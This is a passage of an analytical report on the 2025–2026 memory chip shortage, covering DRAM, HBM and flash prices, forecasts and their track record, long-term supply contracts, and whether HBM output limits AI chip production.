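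The contract price of a common memory chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. It was $37.50 at the end of May, according to 머니투데이's *더 많이 만들어달라" 젠슨 황 한마디에…메모리값 또 뛴다* (2026), so nearly three-quarters of the rise came before the summer.

Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments, measured in bits, were up only about 4%. The average price therefore rose by a factor of

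4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5.

TechRadar doesn't say whether the 4% is also a yearly change. If shipments had grown 20% over the year, prices would still be about 3.9 times as high as a year earlier.

Many buyers pay less than the contract prices for benchmark chips suggest. Analysts usually quote memory prices per gigabit (Gb), an eighth of a gigabyte. At $48, the DDR5 chip costs $3.00 per gigabit, but Counterpoint puts the average for all DRAM at $1.90. This is partly because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of the memory customers buy, according to TrendForce data in MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*. When contract prices rose 45–50% in late 2025, Samsung's average selling price rose about 40%, SK Hynix's about 25% and Micron's 17%. SK Hynix's rose less than Samsung's because it sold more HBM, and Micron's because it had settled its contracts earlier.

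Memory prices have risen more slowly since the summer. Spot prices for 16-gigabit DDR5 fell 0.8% on 6 November, according to Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026), though a single day's fall is weak evidence of a trend.

### HBM

HBM makers and their customers set prices a year at a time, so HBM prices did not follow most of the rise in DRAM prices. In October 2025, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to fall in 2026, because three makers were competing to sell HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, and buyers had ample stocks. Press reports suggest that HBM prices rose instead, though far less than DRAM prices.

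The figures below are estimates, press reports or asking prices, and they assume a stack of 36 GB, which is 288 gigabits.

| Date | What the figure refers to | Per gigabit | Per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | SK Hynix's HBM3E | about $1.20 | mid-$300s |
| November 2025 | SK Hynix's HBM4, for delivery in 2026 | about $1.90 | mid-$500s |
| February 2026 | Samsung's HBM4, asking price | about $2.40 | about $700 |
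| 2026 | HBM4, TrendForce's estimate | $2.05 | $590 |
| October 2026 | SK Hynix's HBM4 for 2027, some volumes | low $3 range | about $900 |
| October 2026 | Samsung's HBM4 for 2027, asking price | mid-to-high $4 range | $1,300–1,400 |
| 2027 | HBM4, TrendForce's forecast | $3.00–5.50 | $860–1,580 |

The November 2025 figures come from 陳's *漲逾150%！韓媒：三星HBM4對輝達供應價格看齊SK海力士*, which also puts Samsung's HBM3E at only about $200. According to 聯合新聞網's *三星HBM4報價 比前一代漲30％*, Samsung's later $700 quote was 20–30% above its HBM3E price. That would make HBM3E cost $540–580, far more than either figure from three months before. Any single report of an HBM price could easily be wrong by a third or more.

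Hart reports a forecast, credited to the Korea Economic Daily, that the price of an HBM4 stack will rise from about $600 in 2026 to $1,300 in 2027. This looks like TrendForce's forecast of a 121% rise applied to one stack. But TrendForce's forecast is for the average price of all HBM, which it expects to rise from $1.74 to $3.84 per gigabit (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). Part of that rise comes from customers moving to newer, more expensive generations. TrendForce expects the price of HBM3E to rise only from roughly $1.50 in 2026 to $2.30–2.50 in 2027.

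The separate forecast for HBM4 itself in IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* has a midpoint of $4.25 per gigabit, or about $1,220 a stack, so $1,300 is plausible but slightly above the middle of the range. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* says Samsung hasn't confirmed its terms. The lower SK Hynix price shows that some customers may pay much less.

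Makers have a strong reason to demand more. HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same silicon wafers, and TrendForce estimates that HBM takes 22% of DRAM wafers in 2026 but supplies only 9% of the bits. The figures appear in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲*. They imply that a wafer of HBM yields about a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM:

(9 ÷ 22) ÷ (91 ÷ 78) ≈ 0.35.

A gigabit of HBM therefore has to sell for almost three times as much as a gigabit of DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer. In mid-2025 HBM cost more than four times as much as DDR5, so it earned more per wafer. In the first quarter of 2026, server DDR5 began to earn more. With ordinary DRAM at about $1.90 per gigabit, HBM would need to cost around $5.40 to match its revenue per wafer, which is well above the average price TrendForce forecasts for 2027. If DRAM prices fell, the HBM price needed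 to match them would fall in proportion, which would weaken the case for raising HBM prices.

### Flash

Flash contract prices rose 33–38% in the last quarter of 2025, and TrendForce forecast a further 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026. Together, the two increases would slightly more than double the price. Bloomberg gives a much larger rise of over 600% between September 2025 and May 2026, which probably covers a single type of chip rather than the whole market.

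Prices fell first in the spot market. A 512-gigabit wafer-stage flash chip fell 35%, from $21.20 in mid-August 2026 to $13.79 on 23 November, according to HeadTopics' *HBM 가격 급등, 낸드플래시 하락세...메모리 반도체 양극화 심화*. Contract prices reacted more slowly. Shanghai Metals Market's *AI Server Growth Demand Supports Q4 Memory Contract Price Uptrend* reports that TrendForce still forecast a rise of 15–20% for the fourth quarter, though one benchmark contract price stopped rising in October after 21 months. TrendForce now expects contract prices to be flat or down by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to fall from the second, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). In July, TrendForce had expected supply to loosen only in the second half of 2027.

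Cheaper flash makes it more attractive to store an idle agent's KV cache there. The next table gives the cost of enough memory chips to hold the roughly 4.5 GB (36-gigabit) cache of one 128,000-token Kimi K2.6 session.

| Memory | Price per gigabit | Chips for one session |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 contract, October 2025 | $0.54 | $20 |
| DDR5 contract, September 2026 | $3.00 | $108 |
| HBM, average for 2026 | $1.74 | $63 |
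| HBM, forecast average for 2027 | $3.84 | $138 |
| Flash, spot, November 2026 | $0.027 | $1 |

Moving caches from HBM to DRAM no longer saves operators much per gigabyte, and at the benchmark price DRAM costs more. DRAM is still useful because operators can add it to a server, while the amount of HBM on a chip is fixed. Spread over four years of continuous use, $108 of DRAM costs about a third of a cent an hour. That excludes the server and its electricity, but renting one H100 costs hundreds of times as much. At these prices, the cost of DRAM for waiting sessions is inconvenient for operators but doesn't prevent them from running agents for long periods.

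### How well the forecasts have done

Forecasters underestimated DRAM prices throughout the rise. In January 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) predicted that prices would rise more than 70% for the year, and they probably rose more than that in the first quarter alone. In May, TrendForce raised its forecast of total memory revenue in 2026 from $552 billion to $889 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：估2027年全球記憶體產值1.28兆美元 年增44%*. Its November forecasts imply about $1 trillion. The research firm IDC did worse, forecasting in June that DRAM revenue would be $419 billion for all of 2026, which the makers had passed by the end of September.

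Forecasts for 2027 have started to be too high instead of too low. On 25 November TrendForce lowered its forecasts for both DRAM and flash, according to 聯合新聞網's *中系 CSP 需求下修壓抑價格展望 2027年記憶體產值增速放緩*. The new DRAM figure, $1.15 trillion, is still 27% above its May forecast, so the cut reversed only part of the earlier increases.

A week earlier, TrendForce had published a quarterly forecast of conventional DRAM prices, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It forecast increases of 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, then 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5%, and 0–5% in the four quarters of 2027. At the midpoints of these ranges, DRAM would cost about a third more at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, and TrendForce's later forecast also allows for no increase in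 the second half of that year.

Memory prices have seldom levelled off gently. Micron's average DRAM price fell by almost half in its 2023 financial year, then rose slightly more than 10% in 2024 and a little over 40% in 2025, which still left it between 10% and 25% below its 2022 level. In financial 2026 it rose about 180%. Some of the later rise reflects a growing share of expensive products, such as HBM, in Micron's sales.

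According to TechRadar, almost nobody in the supply chain expects DRAM prices to fall. That agreement is weak evidence that they won't, because forecasters who all rely on current orders can all miss the moment when customers stop ordering. Actual price increases were sometimes at least double what TrendForce had forecast a few weeks earlier. An error of the same size in the other direction would mean that prices fall substantially in 2027, instead of rising slightly as TrendForce forecasts.

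### What dearer memory adds to the cost of computing

Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip was already rising before the shortage. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the parts in chips designed by NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, then multiplied it by the number of each chip produced.

| Part | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% |
| Processor silicon | 14% | 13% |
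| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Memory's share of spending on AI chip parts in late 2025 is 60–67% if only the cost of HBM is uncertain, and 54–73% if the estimates of all other costs are also wrong, in the opposite direction from the HBM estimate. Total spending on parts rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* attributes about $20 billion of the increase to HBM.

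Most of this growth probably came from larger quantities of HBM, since its price changed little before 2026. Companies bought many more chips, and newer chips carry more memory. If the average price of HBM now rises 121% and nothing else changes, the parts of an AI chip will cost about 76% more, and memory will make up 79% of their total cost.

But parts are only a fraction of what a customer pays. Epoch AI's cost of parts excludes the chip designer's profit and everything outside the chip's own package and board, such as networks, host processors, cooling and buildings.

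This example assumes round figures of $50,000 for an accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks and another $50,000 per accelerator for the rest of the data centre. The accelerator price is in line with the earlier estimate of $0.5 million for a server with eight B200s, which is $62,500 per chip including its share of the server. The second column assumes that the chip designer passes on the extra cost of HBM dollar for dollar.

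| | Stacks at $600 | Stacks at $1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight stacks | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| Price of the accelerator | $50,000 | $55,600 |
| HBM's share of that price | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Whole data centre, per accelerator | $100,000 | $105,600 |
| HBM's share of that cost | 4.8% | 9.8% |

More than doubling the price of HBM raises the price of the accelerator by 11% and the cost of the data centre by less than 6%. The designer's markup could add more than the HBM itself. If memory is 63% of the cost of parts at the lower HBM price and the designer keeps the same percentage markup on parts, the accelerator would sell for about $87,000 and the whole data centre would cost 37% more. Competition and long-term contracts make such a large increase unlikely, but NVIDIA could well raise its price by more than the $5,600 in added HBM cost.

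Ordinary DRAM can add as much to the rise in data-centre costs as HBM. The eight-chip servers in SemiAnalysis' tests had 3 TB of it for storing caches, or 375 GB per accelerator. At contract prices for 16-gigabit DDR5, 375 GB cost about $1,600 in October 2025 and $9,000 in September 2026. This increase and the higher price of HBM together raise the cost of the data centre by $13,000 per accelerator, or 13%. A company with a fixed budget could then buy 11–12% fewer accelerators. The computing capacity that chip makers sell has lately grown about 2.5 times a year, so this loss equals roughly seven weeks of growth.

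TrendForce's figures for the large cloud companies are far higher. In August 2026, its *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take up 47% of these companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending grew 50%. For every $100 spent in 2026, $53 would go to things other than memory. In 2027, the total would rise to $150, but only $48 would go to those other things. If the prices of those things stayed constant, the companies would get 9% less of them. This would be strong evidence that memory slows the expansion of computing.

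Cloud companies also buy storage and ordinary servers, in which memory is a much larger part of the cost, so memory's share of their overall spending should be higher than in the example. Even so, 68% seems too high, although the direction of the forecast is more believable. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory revenue in 2027, and it names the effect of memory prices on investment plans as a key uncertainty.

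Chip designers may respond by using less memory. According to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*, several are considering stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, which would reduce the memory in an accelerator with eight stacks from 288 GB to 192 GB. TrendForce expects the shorter stacks to cost 10–20% more per gigabit, because each still needs its own base die. If a twelve-layer stack costs $1,300, eight shorter stacks would cost about $8,000, roughly $2,400 less than eight twelve-layer ones. The same supply of HBM would be enough for 50% more accelerators, but each would have much less room for long contexts.

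### What prices can and cannot show

A price rise this large is good evidence that DRAM is scarce. Makers had a strong incentive to sell more, yet DRAM shipments barely grew, and shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%. But the rise is a poor guide to the size of the shortage. Makers can't add output quickly, and cloud companies would rather overpay for DRAM than leave expensive GPUs idle, so even a small shortfall can multiply the price. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) puts the 2026 DRAM shortfall at only 1–2%.

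Some of the demand also comes from buyers who fear shortages. American cloud companies have been bringing orders forward since late 2025. A year later, PC makers kept adding to their purchases despite worries about weak sales, because they expected shortages in 2027, according to MegaObzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года*. Stockpiling raises prices now and lowers them later, when companies use what they have stored. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much memory companies have stockpiled.

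Market power is another possible cause. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned 90.5% of DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2025, and they can strengthen their position in HBM talks by threatening to use the wafers for DDR5. But TrendForce reported in July 2026 that makers were getting as many bits as they could from existing factories, which companies holding back output to raise prices would not do. They had been more cautious about investment. In late 2025 they planned to increase DRAM investment by only about 14% in 2026, and Evertiq's *Memory industry to maintain cautious capex in 2026* (2025) links the industry's restraint to years of volatile prices.

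That restraint is part of the industry's usual cycle, in which low prices discourage investment, a shortage follows, and new factories eventually bring prices down. The 2016–2018 boom lasted about nine quarters. The present one began in the third quarter of 2025, so it would end in the third quarter of 2027 if it lasted as long. One earlier boom is weak evidence for a forecast, particularly since the average DRAM price is already nearly twice the 2018 peak for server memory, which was about $1 per gigabit.

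Prices alone don't show whether AI companies are getting fewer chips than they would if memory were plentiful. They may be avoiding that by paying enough to outbid phone and PC makers. In late 2026, Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for flash drives because they couldn't get enough GPUs to go with them, so the supply of GPUs was limiting those companies more than the supply of flash.

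## Whether memory production limits the number of AI chips

A shortage of HBM limits the number of AI chips only if chip makers have enough of everything else to build more. They probably did in the second half of 2025 and probably still do, although the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the most quoted figure. HBM output has grown quickly, so AI chip sales have kept growing despite the shortage.

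### From wafer to AI chip

HBM starts as DRAM circuits on a silicon wafer. The memory maker etches thousands of holes through each chip, fills them with metal to carry signals up the stack, and grinds the wafer very thin. It then cuts up the wafer, tests the chips, bonds eight or more of them on top of a base die, and tests the finished stack.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, usually does the final assembly, or packaging. Its process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), puts the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that packaging begins about eight weeks before a finished chip is sold. If packaging fails, the processor and every attached stack are lost. An accelerator with eight twelve-layer stacks contains 96 DRAM chips, so failures are expensive, but Epoch AI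 puts the success rate at 95–99% for the older version of CoWoS.

Micron's Manish Bhatia says that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). A summary of an earlier Micron earnings call, Dafinchi's *MU (2025 - Q3)*, puts the ratio for HBM4 above three and "moving towards 4". TrendForce's figures for wafers and bits imply a slightly lower ratio, about 2.9.

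Much of the difference comes from the space taken up by the vertical connections, which helps explain why SK Hynix's DDR4 is 85% denser than its HBM3. Stacking also wastes chips. If 99% of bonds succeed, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks work, so the maker needs 13% more chips. Together, the density gap and the stacking losses account for a ratio of about 2.1. The rest probably comes from chips that fail testing before they are stacked, and from DDR5 being denser than DDR4.

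If a gigabyte of HBM requires three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the 288 GB of HBM in one accelerator uses wafers that could have produced about 860 GB of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each.

### Why new factories take years

A memory maker can get more HBM from an existing factory by making less DDR5, or by moving to a newer process that fits more bits on each wafer. Beyond that, it needs a new building with clean rooms and equipment.

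| Project | When output should begin |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix's first factory in Yongin, South Korea | Ramping up in 2027 |
| Micron's first new factory in Idaho | Mid-2027 |
| Micron's new factory in Japan | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron's second new factory in Idaho | After 2028 |
| A $13 billion SK Hynix plant | 2030 |

The SK Hynix dates come from Under30CEO's *Memory Chip Shortage* and Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. Micron announced its first Idaho factory in 2022, nearly five years before its first wafers are due. Micron had begun designing the second by September 2025 and expected extra capacity only after 2028, more than three years later. The Japanese project is a little faster, with first shipments due about two and a half years after PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky-high DRAM prices could run past 2028* reported the plan in December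 2025.

More money speeds up new memory production only slightly. Micron raised its capital spending for the 2026 financial year to about $20 billion and brought its first Idaho wafers forward from the second half of 2027 to mid-2027, according to MarketBeat (2025). According to Epoch AI, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and even for the lithography machines. After its first wafers, a new line still needs time to reach good yields, and HBM customers test a product at length before they buy it.

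Memory makers were also reluctant to expand production. In late 2025, Samsung told investors that it would "minimize the risk of oversupply" and put long-term profitability ahead of rapid expansion. At the time, it said it could fill only 70% of its DRAM orders. That figure probably overstates the shortage, because customers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need.

By July 2026, Samsung had become bolder and was planning to expand capacity by about half within the year, according to 莊 in *分析師反駁記憶體會供過於求！DRAM、HBM至少缺貨到2027年*. That figure is very unlikely to cover all of Samsung's DRAM, because TrendForce had expected the whole industry's supply to grow by only 23% in 2026. It may refer to HBM.

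### Which part ran short in 2025

Epoch AI produced the most quoted evidence that memory limited the number of AI chips. In March 2026 it estimated that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon had used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. It concluded that HBM and packaging were the main bottlenecks. Its later estimates for 2025 are about 90% of HBM, 87% of packaging and 10% of processor wafers.

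Epoch started from its estimates of how many chips each company sold. It added chips that were still in production or in stock, and moved each chip's parts back to the quarter in which the company would have used them. It then calculated the value of the HBM as

(chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte) ÷ share of packages that work.

For example, a million B300s with 288 GB each, at $10 per gigabyte and a 95% packaging success rate, would need about $3 billion of HBM. Epoch divided the total by the size of the HBM market, which Micron had put at $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

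The quarterly estimates suggest the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during the year. The table shows the four companies' combined share of supply.

| | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

The annual figures are fairly reliable. TrendForce's estimates for the same four companies add up to 95% of HBM in 2025, and Epoch's packaging estimates for NVIDIA and AMD are close to JP Morgan's. But the result is sensitive to the assumed price of HBM. If the companies paid 10% more per gigabyte than Epoch assumed and the market stayed the same size, their share would be 99% instead of 90%. In about 5% of Epoch's simulations, the companies used more HBM than the world produced. The quarterly shares are less certain, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, because nobody outside the companies knows when they acquired their stocks.

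More importantly, a high share doesn't show that HBM is scarce. HBM has few uses outside AI, so AI chips would take nearly all of it even during a glut. In 2024, much of the HBM that the four companies didn't buy went into AI chips in China. The rise from about two-thirds to 90% therefore reflects American export controls as well as stronger demand.

The comparison with packaging has another flaw. Epoch measures packaging supply by TSMC's capacity but HBM supply by what the makers sold, so idle production lines would lower the share for packaging but not for HBM.

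The state of the market is better evidence. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2025, and in October of that year SK Hynix said it had sold out for 2026 too, according to Jacobs's *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026*. Micron had allocated all its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025. As evidence against a shortage, TrendForce forecast in October 2025 that HBM prices would fall, partly because buyers had ample stocks. NVIDIA held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch assumes that about half of the portion meant for AI chips was HBM, or about $1.4 billion, which NVIDIA would use in roughly two weeks. NVIDIA needs HBM eight weeks before it sells a chip, so this modest reserve is weak evidence against a shortage.

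Processor wafers were also in short supply, but AI companies could get more by outbidding makers of phone and PC chips. They couldn't do this with HBM, because the only other bidders were AI companies. As AI's share of advanced wafers grows, there will be fewer left to win from other chipmakers, particularly since NVIDIA's Rubin chips use TSMC's heavily booked 3-nanometre process.

Packaging could also become a tighter limit than memory again. According to the estimates Epoch AI uses, packaging capacity grew by 87% during 2025 but is due to grow by only about 43% during 2026, from about 70,000 wafers a month to 100,000. Epoch nevertheless expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027.

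### Who has reserved the supply

Memory makers used to renew contracts every quarter or every year. In December 2025, Samsung was still refusing longer contracts because it didn't want to commit its output to particular customers while prices were rising. By April 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were both pressing customers to sign them. CNews' *Крупные производители микросхем заставляют облачных и GPU-гигантов перейти на долгосрочные контракты* (2026), citing BusinessKorea, reports terms of three to five years for cloud companies and three years for GPU makers. At that point, the new terms applied only to HBM.

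SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years. The agreements cover more than half of its total capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約*. The company also says it has sold all its DRAM and HBM capacity through 2029. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "sold" includes commitments less firm than these agreements.

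The agreements give customers priority but not low prices. Prices at SK Hynix follow the market within an agreed range. Some contracts set a minimum price that customers must pay even if the market price falls below it. Micron has take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for the memory whether or not they still want it. Its customers have backed these with $22 billion in commitments, about $18 billion of it in cash deposits, according to S&P Global. The total is less than half of the $50 billion Micron later expected to earn in a single quarter, so the deposits cover only a small part of several years' purchases.

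These agreements mostly determine who gets AI chips and have little immediate effect on how many are made. NVIDIA's share of the world's HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and a company that large can easily commit to five years of purchases. A start-up with a new chip design usually can't, because it doesn't know whether its product will sell. It would have to compete for the remaining supply, choose a design that needs no HBM, or find a larger partner with a contract.

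Even with a contract, a small buyer may not get enough memory. Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, says its suppliers deliver less than it needs. It buys the rest on the spot market, where memory costs 30–50% more than under contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*. HBM buyers can't make up a shortfall this way, because makers sell nearly all HBM under contract.

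The deposits may increase output later, since the makers can use them to build factories. Price floors and take-or-pay terms also make building less risky, because the customers will bear part of the loss if demand for AI falls.

### China and export controls

American restrictions on selling HBM to China took effect in December 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled it beforehand. Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks that month, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Epoch AI cites. That was enough for about 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which use four stacks each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei was selling about 100,000 a quarter in early 2024, though its newer chips need more memory.

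Chinese memory makers are growing but have so far done little to ease the shortage. Team Group estimates the market share of CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes flash, at almost 10%. It says most high-end memory still comes from the established producers.

The controls left more HBM for American chip designers, but they also tied some of it up in unshipped chips. NVIDIA reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably intended for China. At 141 GB each, those chips held as much HBM as 340,000 B300s.

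### What chip sales show

Despite the shortage, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown within that period, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin. Memory hasn't stopped the expansion of AI computing, but it could still be limiting how fast it grows, because the limit can rise from year to year and sales might have grown faster with more HBM.

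Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its AI chips, called TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was 65% more than in the second quarter, and their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

One company can grow this quickly even if total HBM supply is fixed. Google's TPUs used about 8% of the world's HBM in 2025. If that was still their share in the second quarter of 2026, 65% more chips would need roughly another 5% of world supply, or somewhat more if each new chip has more memory. Google could have got this from existing stocks, through a long-term agreement or by taking supply that would have gone to a competitor. The jump is good evidence that a large customer could still get HBM, but we can infer little from it about total supply.

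The growth of 2025 will be hard to repeat in the same way. The four American designers spent 2.6 times as much on HBM as in 2024, going by Epoch's estimates, while the whole market grew only 1.94-fold. Their growth breaks down into

1.94 (a larger market) × 1.34 (a larger share of it) ≈ 2.6.

Without the larger share, they would have had about a quarter less HBM. They already take nearly all the HBM produced, so they now depend on higher production or on chips that need less memory for the same arithmetic.

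Rubin should help with the second. The next table divides each NVIDIA chip's HBM by its 8-bit arithmetic speed relative to an H100's. The Rubin figure is based on the assumptions that the chip has eight 36 GB stacks and that its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed.

| Chip | HBM (GB) | Speed in H100s | HBM per H100-equivalent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 1.0 | 80 |
| H200 | 141 | 1.0 | 141 |
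| B200 | 180 | 2.3 | 79 |
| GB300 | 278 | 2.5 | 110 |
| Rubin | 288 | 8.8 | 33 |

A gigabyte of HBM supports more than three times as much arithmetic in Rubin as in the GB300. Switching to Rubin could therefore keep total arithmetic growing quickly even if HBM output grows slowly, provided companies can get enough processors and packaging. Training benefits most, while agents with long contexts benefit less because Rubin has hardly any more room for their caches. By Epoch's index, Rubin's agent capacity is about 2.2 times the GB300's.

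### How much memory AI can take from phones and PCs

So far, AI companies have got part of their memory at the expense of other buyers. TrendForce expects smartphone production to fall by 15–20% in 2026 and notebook shipments by about 10%, according to TechSpot's *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027*. MegaObzor reports that supplies of PC memory may shrink in 2027 as memory makers move more capacity to servers.

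To estimate this reserve roughly, suppose the world makes 1.2 billion phones a year with 8 GB of DRAM each, and 250 million PCs with 16 GB each. Together they use 13.6 billion GB. If each bit of HBM displaces three bits of ordinary DRAM, the same wafers could produce about 4.5 billion GB of HBM.

Revenue and average prices in the third quarter of 2026 imply that the world makes about 51 billion GB of DRAM a year. HBM's 9% share of that is 4.6 billion GB. So even if every wafer now used for phones and PCs went to HBM, HBM output would only about double, and the HBM market nearly doubled in 2025. The declines in phones and PCs that TrendForce expects in 2026 would free enough wafers to make the HBM for two to three million accelerators with 288 GB each.

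How long the reserve lasts depends mainly on how fast HBM output grows. By the same figures, HBM uses 22% of DRAM wafers in 2026, phones and PCs about 23%, and everything else, mostly servers, about 55%. The table shows how much would be left for phones and PCs, as a percentage of 2026 capacity, if total capacity and the "everything else" group both grew by 20% a year.

| Year | If HBM doubles every year | If HBM grows by 50% a year |
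|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23 | 23 |
| 2027 | 10 | 21 |
| 2028 | Nothing | 15 |
| 2029 | Nothing | 4 |

With yearly doubling, the reserve runs out early in 2028. If total capacity grew by 30% a year instead, the reserve would still be almost gone by the end of 2028. With 50% growth, it would last until about 2029 or 2030.

AI would never get the entire memory supply. Phone makers would pay a great deal for the last of their memory, and memory makers now earn more per wafer from server DDR5 than from HBM, so they have less reason to convert production lines to HBM. HBM also needs its own stacking and testing equipment. AI will therefore probably reach the limit of what it can take earlier than the table suggests, at about the time the new factories in Yongin and Idaho start up.

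### How long the shortage might last

Forecasts of when the shortage will end line up closely with the interests of the people making them.

SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, and its chief executive has warned that 2027 could be the tightest year in the industry's history. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September 2026 that the market would be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, according to Digitec's *Trendforce*. The chairman of the memory-module maker ADATA expects shortages for ten more years. By contrast, Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, expects prices to start falling in the second half of 2027 and accuses suppliers of exaggerating the shortage.

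| Forecaster | When the market eases | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| ADATA | In about ten years | Sells memory, and its stocks gain value as prices rise |
| SK Hynix | After 2030 | Sells memory and is negotiating long contracts |
| Micron | After its 2028 financial year | Sells memory |
| Team Group | Second half of 2028 or later | Sells memory modules |
| TrendForce | Early 2028, or late 2027 | Sells market research to both sides |
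| Acer | Second half of 2027 | Buys memory |

TrendForce has the least obvious stake in the answer. 聯合新聞網's *DRAM漲價潮恐反轉！集邦：2028年轉跌 悲觀情境提前至2027年底* describes TrendForce's two scenarios from November 2026. In the main scenario, contract prices for conventional DRAM level off in late 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic one, server makers cut orders and run down stocks, and prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

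Digitec points out that TrendForce's forecast covers conventional DRAM, while the makers mean all memory, including HBM. Supply can also stay short while prices level off. But a price decline starting in January 2028 would begin in the middle of Micron's 2028 financial year, which is hard to reconcile with a much tighter market.

莊 reports that Jaden Mealy, an investment analyst, sees a risk of a worse reversal, with a sudden collapse in 2027 or 2028 if companies have overinvested in AI, because the memory makers have based their expansion on demand growing until then. Pythia Research, an investment research firm, by contrast expects supplies of DRAM and HBM to stay fairly tight even after new factories open around 2028, and thinks a glut of flash is more likely.

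Such forecasts have a poor track record. In October 2025, Counterpoint projected an HBM market of about $43 billion by 2027. Epoch estimates that sales in the last quarter of 2025 were already at an annual rate of $45 billion. Also in October, SK Hynix said that OpenAI's planned Stargate data centres alone would need more than twice the industry's existing HBM capacity, but a plan that large is a poor predictor of actual orders.

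How companies use their money is a little more informative. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders under its 2026 programme. Inc. Russia (2026) puts the company's spending on new capacity this year at $30 billion or more, up from about $23 billion in 2025. A company certain of a shortage until 2030 might invest more of its profits, but much of the payout comes from a one-off gain on SK Hynix's stake in the flash maker Kioxia, and extra money can't do much to speed up construction. Investors also seem doubtful, since SK Hynix's shares were almost 50% below their mid-year peak even after jumping on its record results in October.

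Whether the end of the shortage leads to more AI chips depends on why it ends. TrendForce's forecast relies partly on new factories and partly on weaker demand. It cites limits on electric power, less political support for data centres after the American midterm elections, and the possibility that NVIDIA will lend less to smaller cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* adds new export rules that have already stopped some shipments of AI servers to South-East Asia. New factories would let chip makers build more AI chips. But if memory becomes plentiful because customers can't power, finance or import the chips, those constraints will limit AI computing, and cheaper memory won't increase it much.

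## How AI forecasters have judged memory as a limit

In 2024, Epoch AI treated memory as part of chip supply and expected electric power to limit AI first. By 2026 it estimated memory separately, and two of its researchers expected a shortage of computing power for long-context work, mainly because demand was growing so fast. None of these forecasts predicts that memory will stop AI's growth. A two-year memory shortage would probably delay growth in computing power by about six months, which is small compared with the forecasts' other uncertainties.

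### Epoch's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examines whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The report estimates the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow by 2030.

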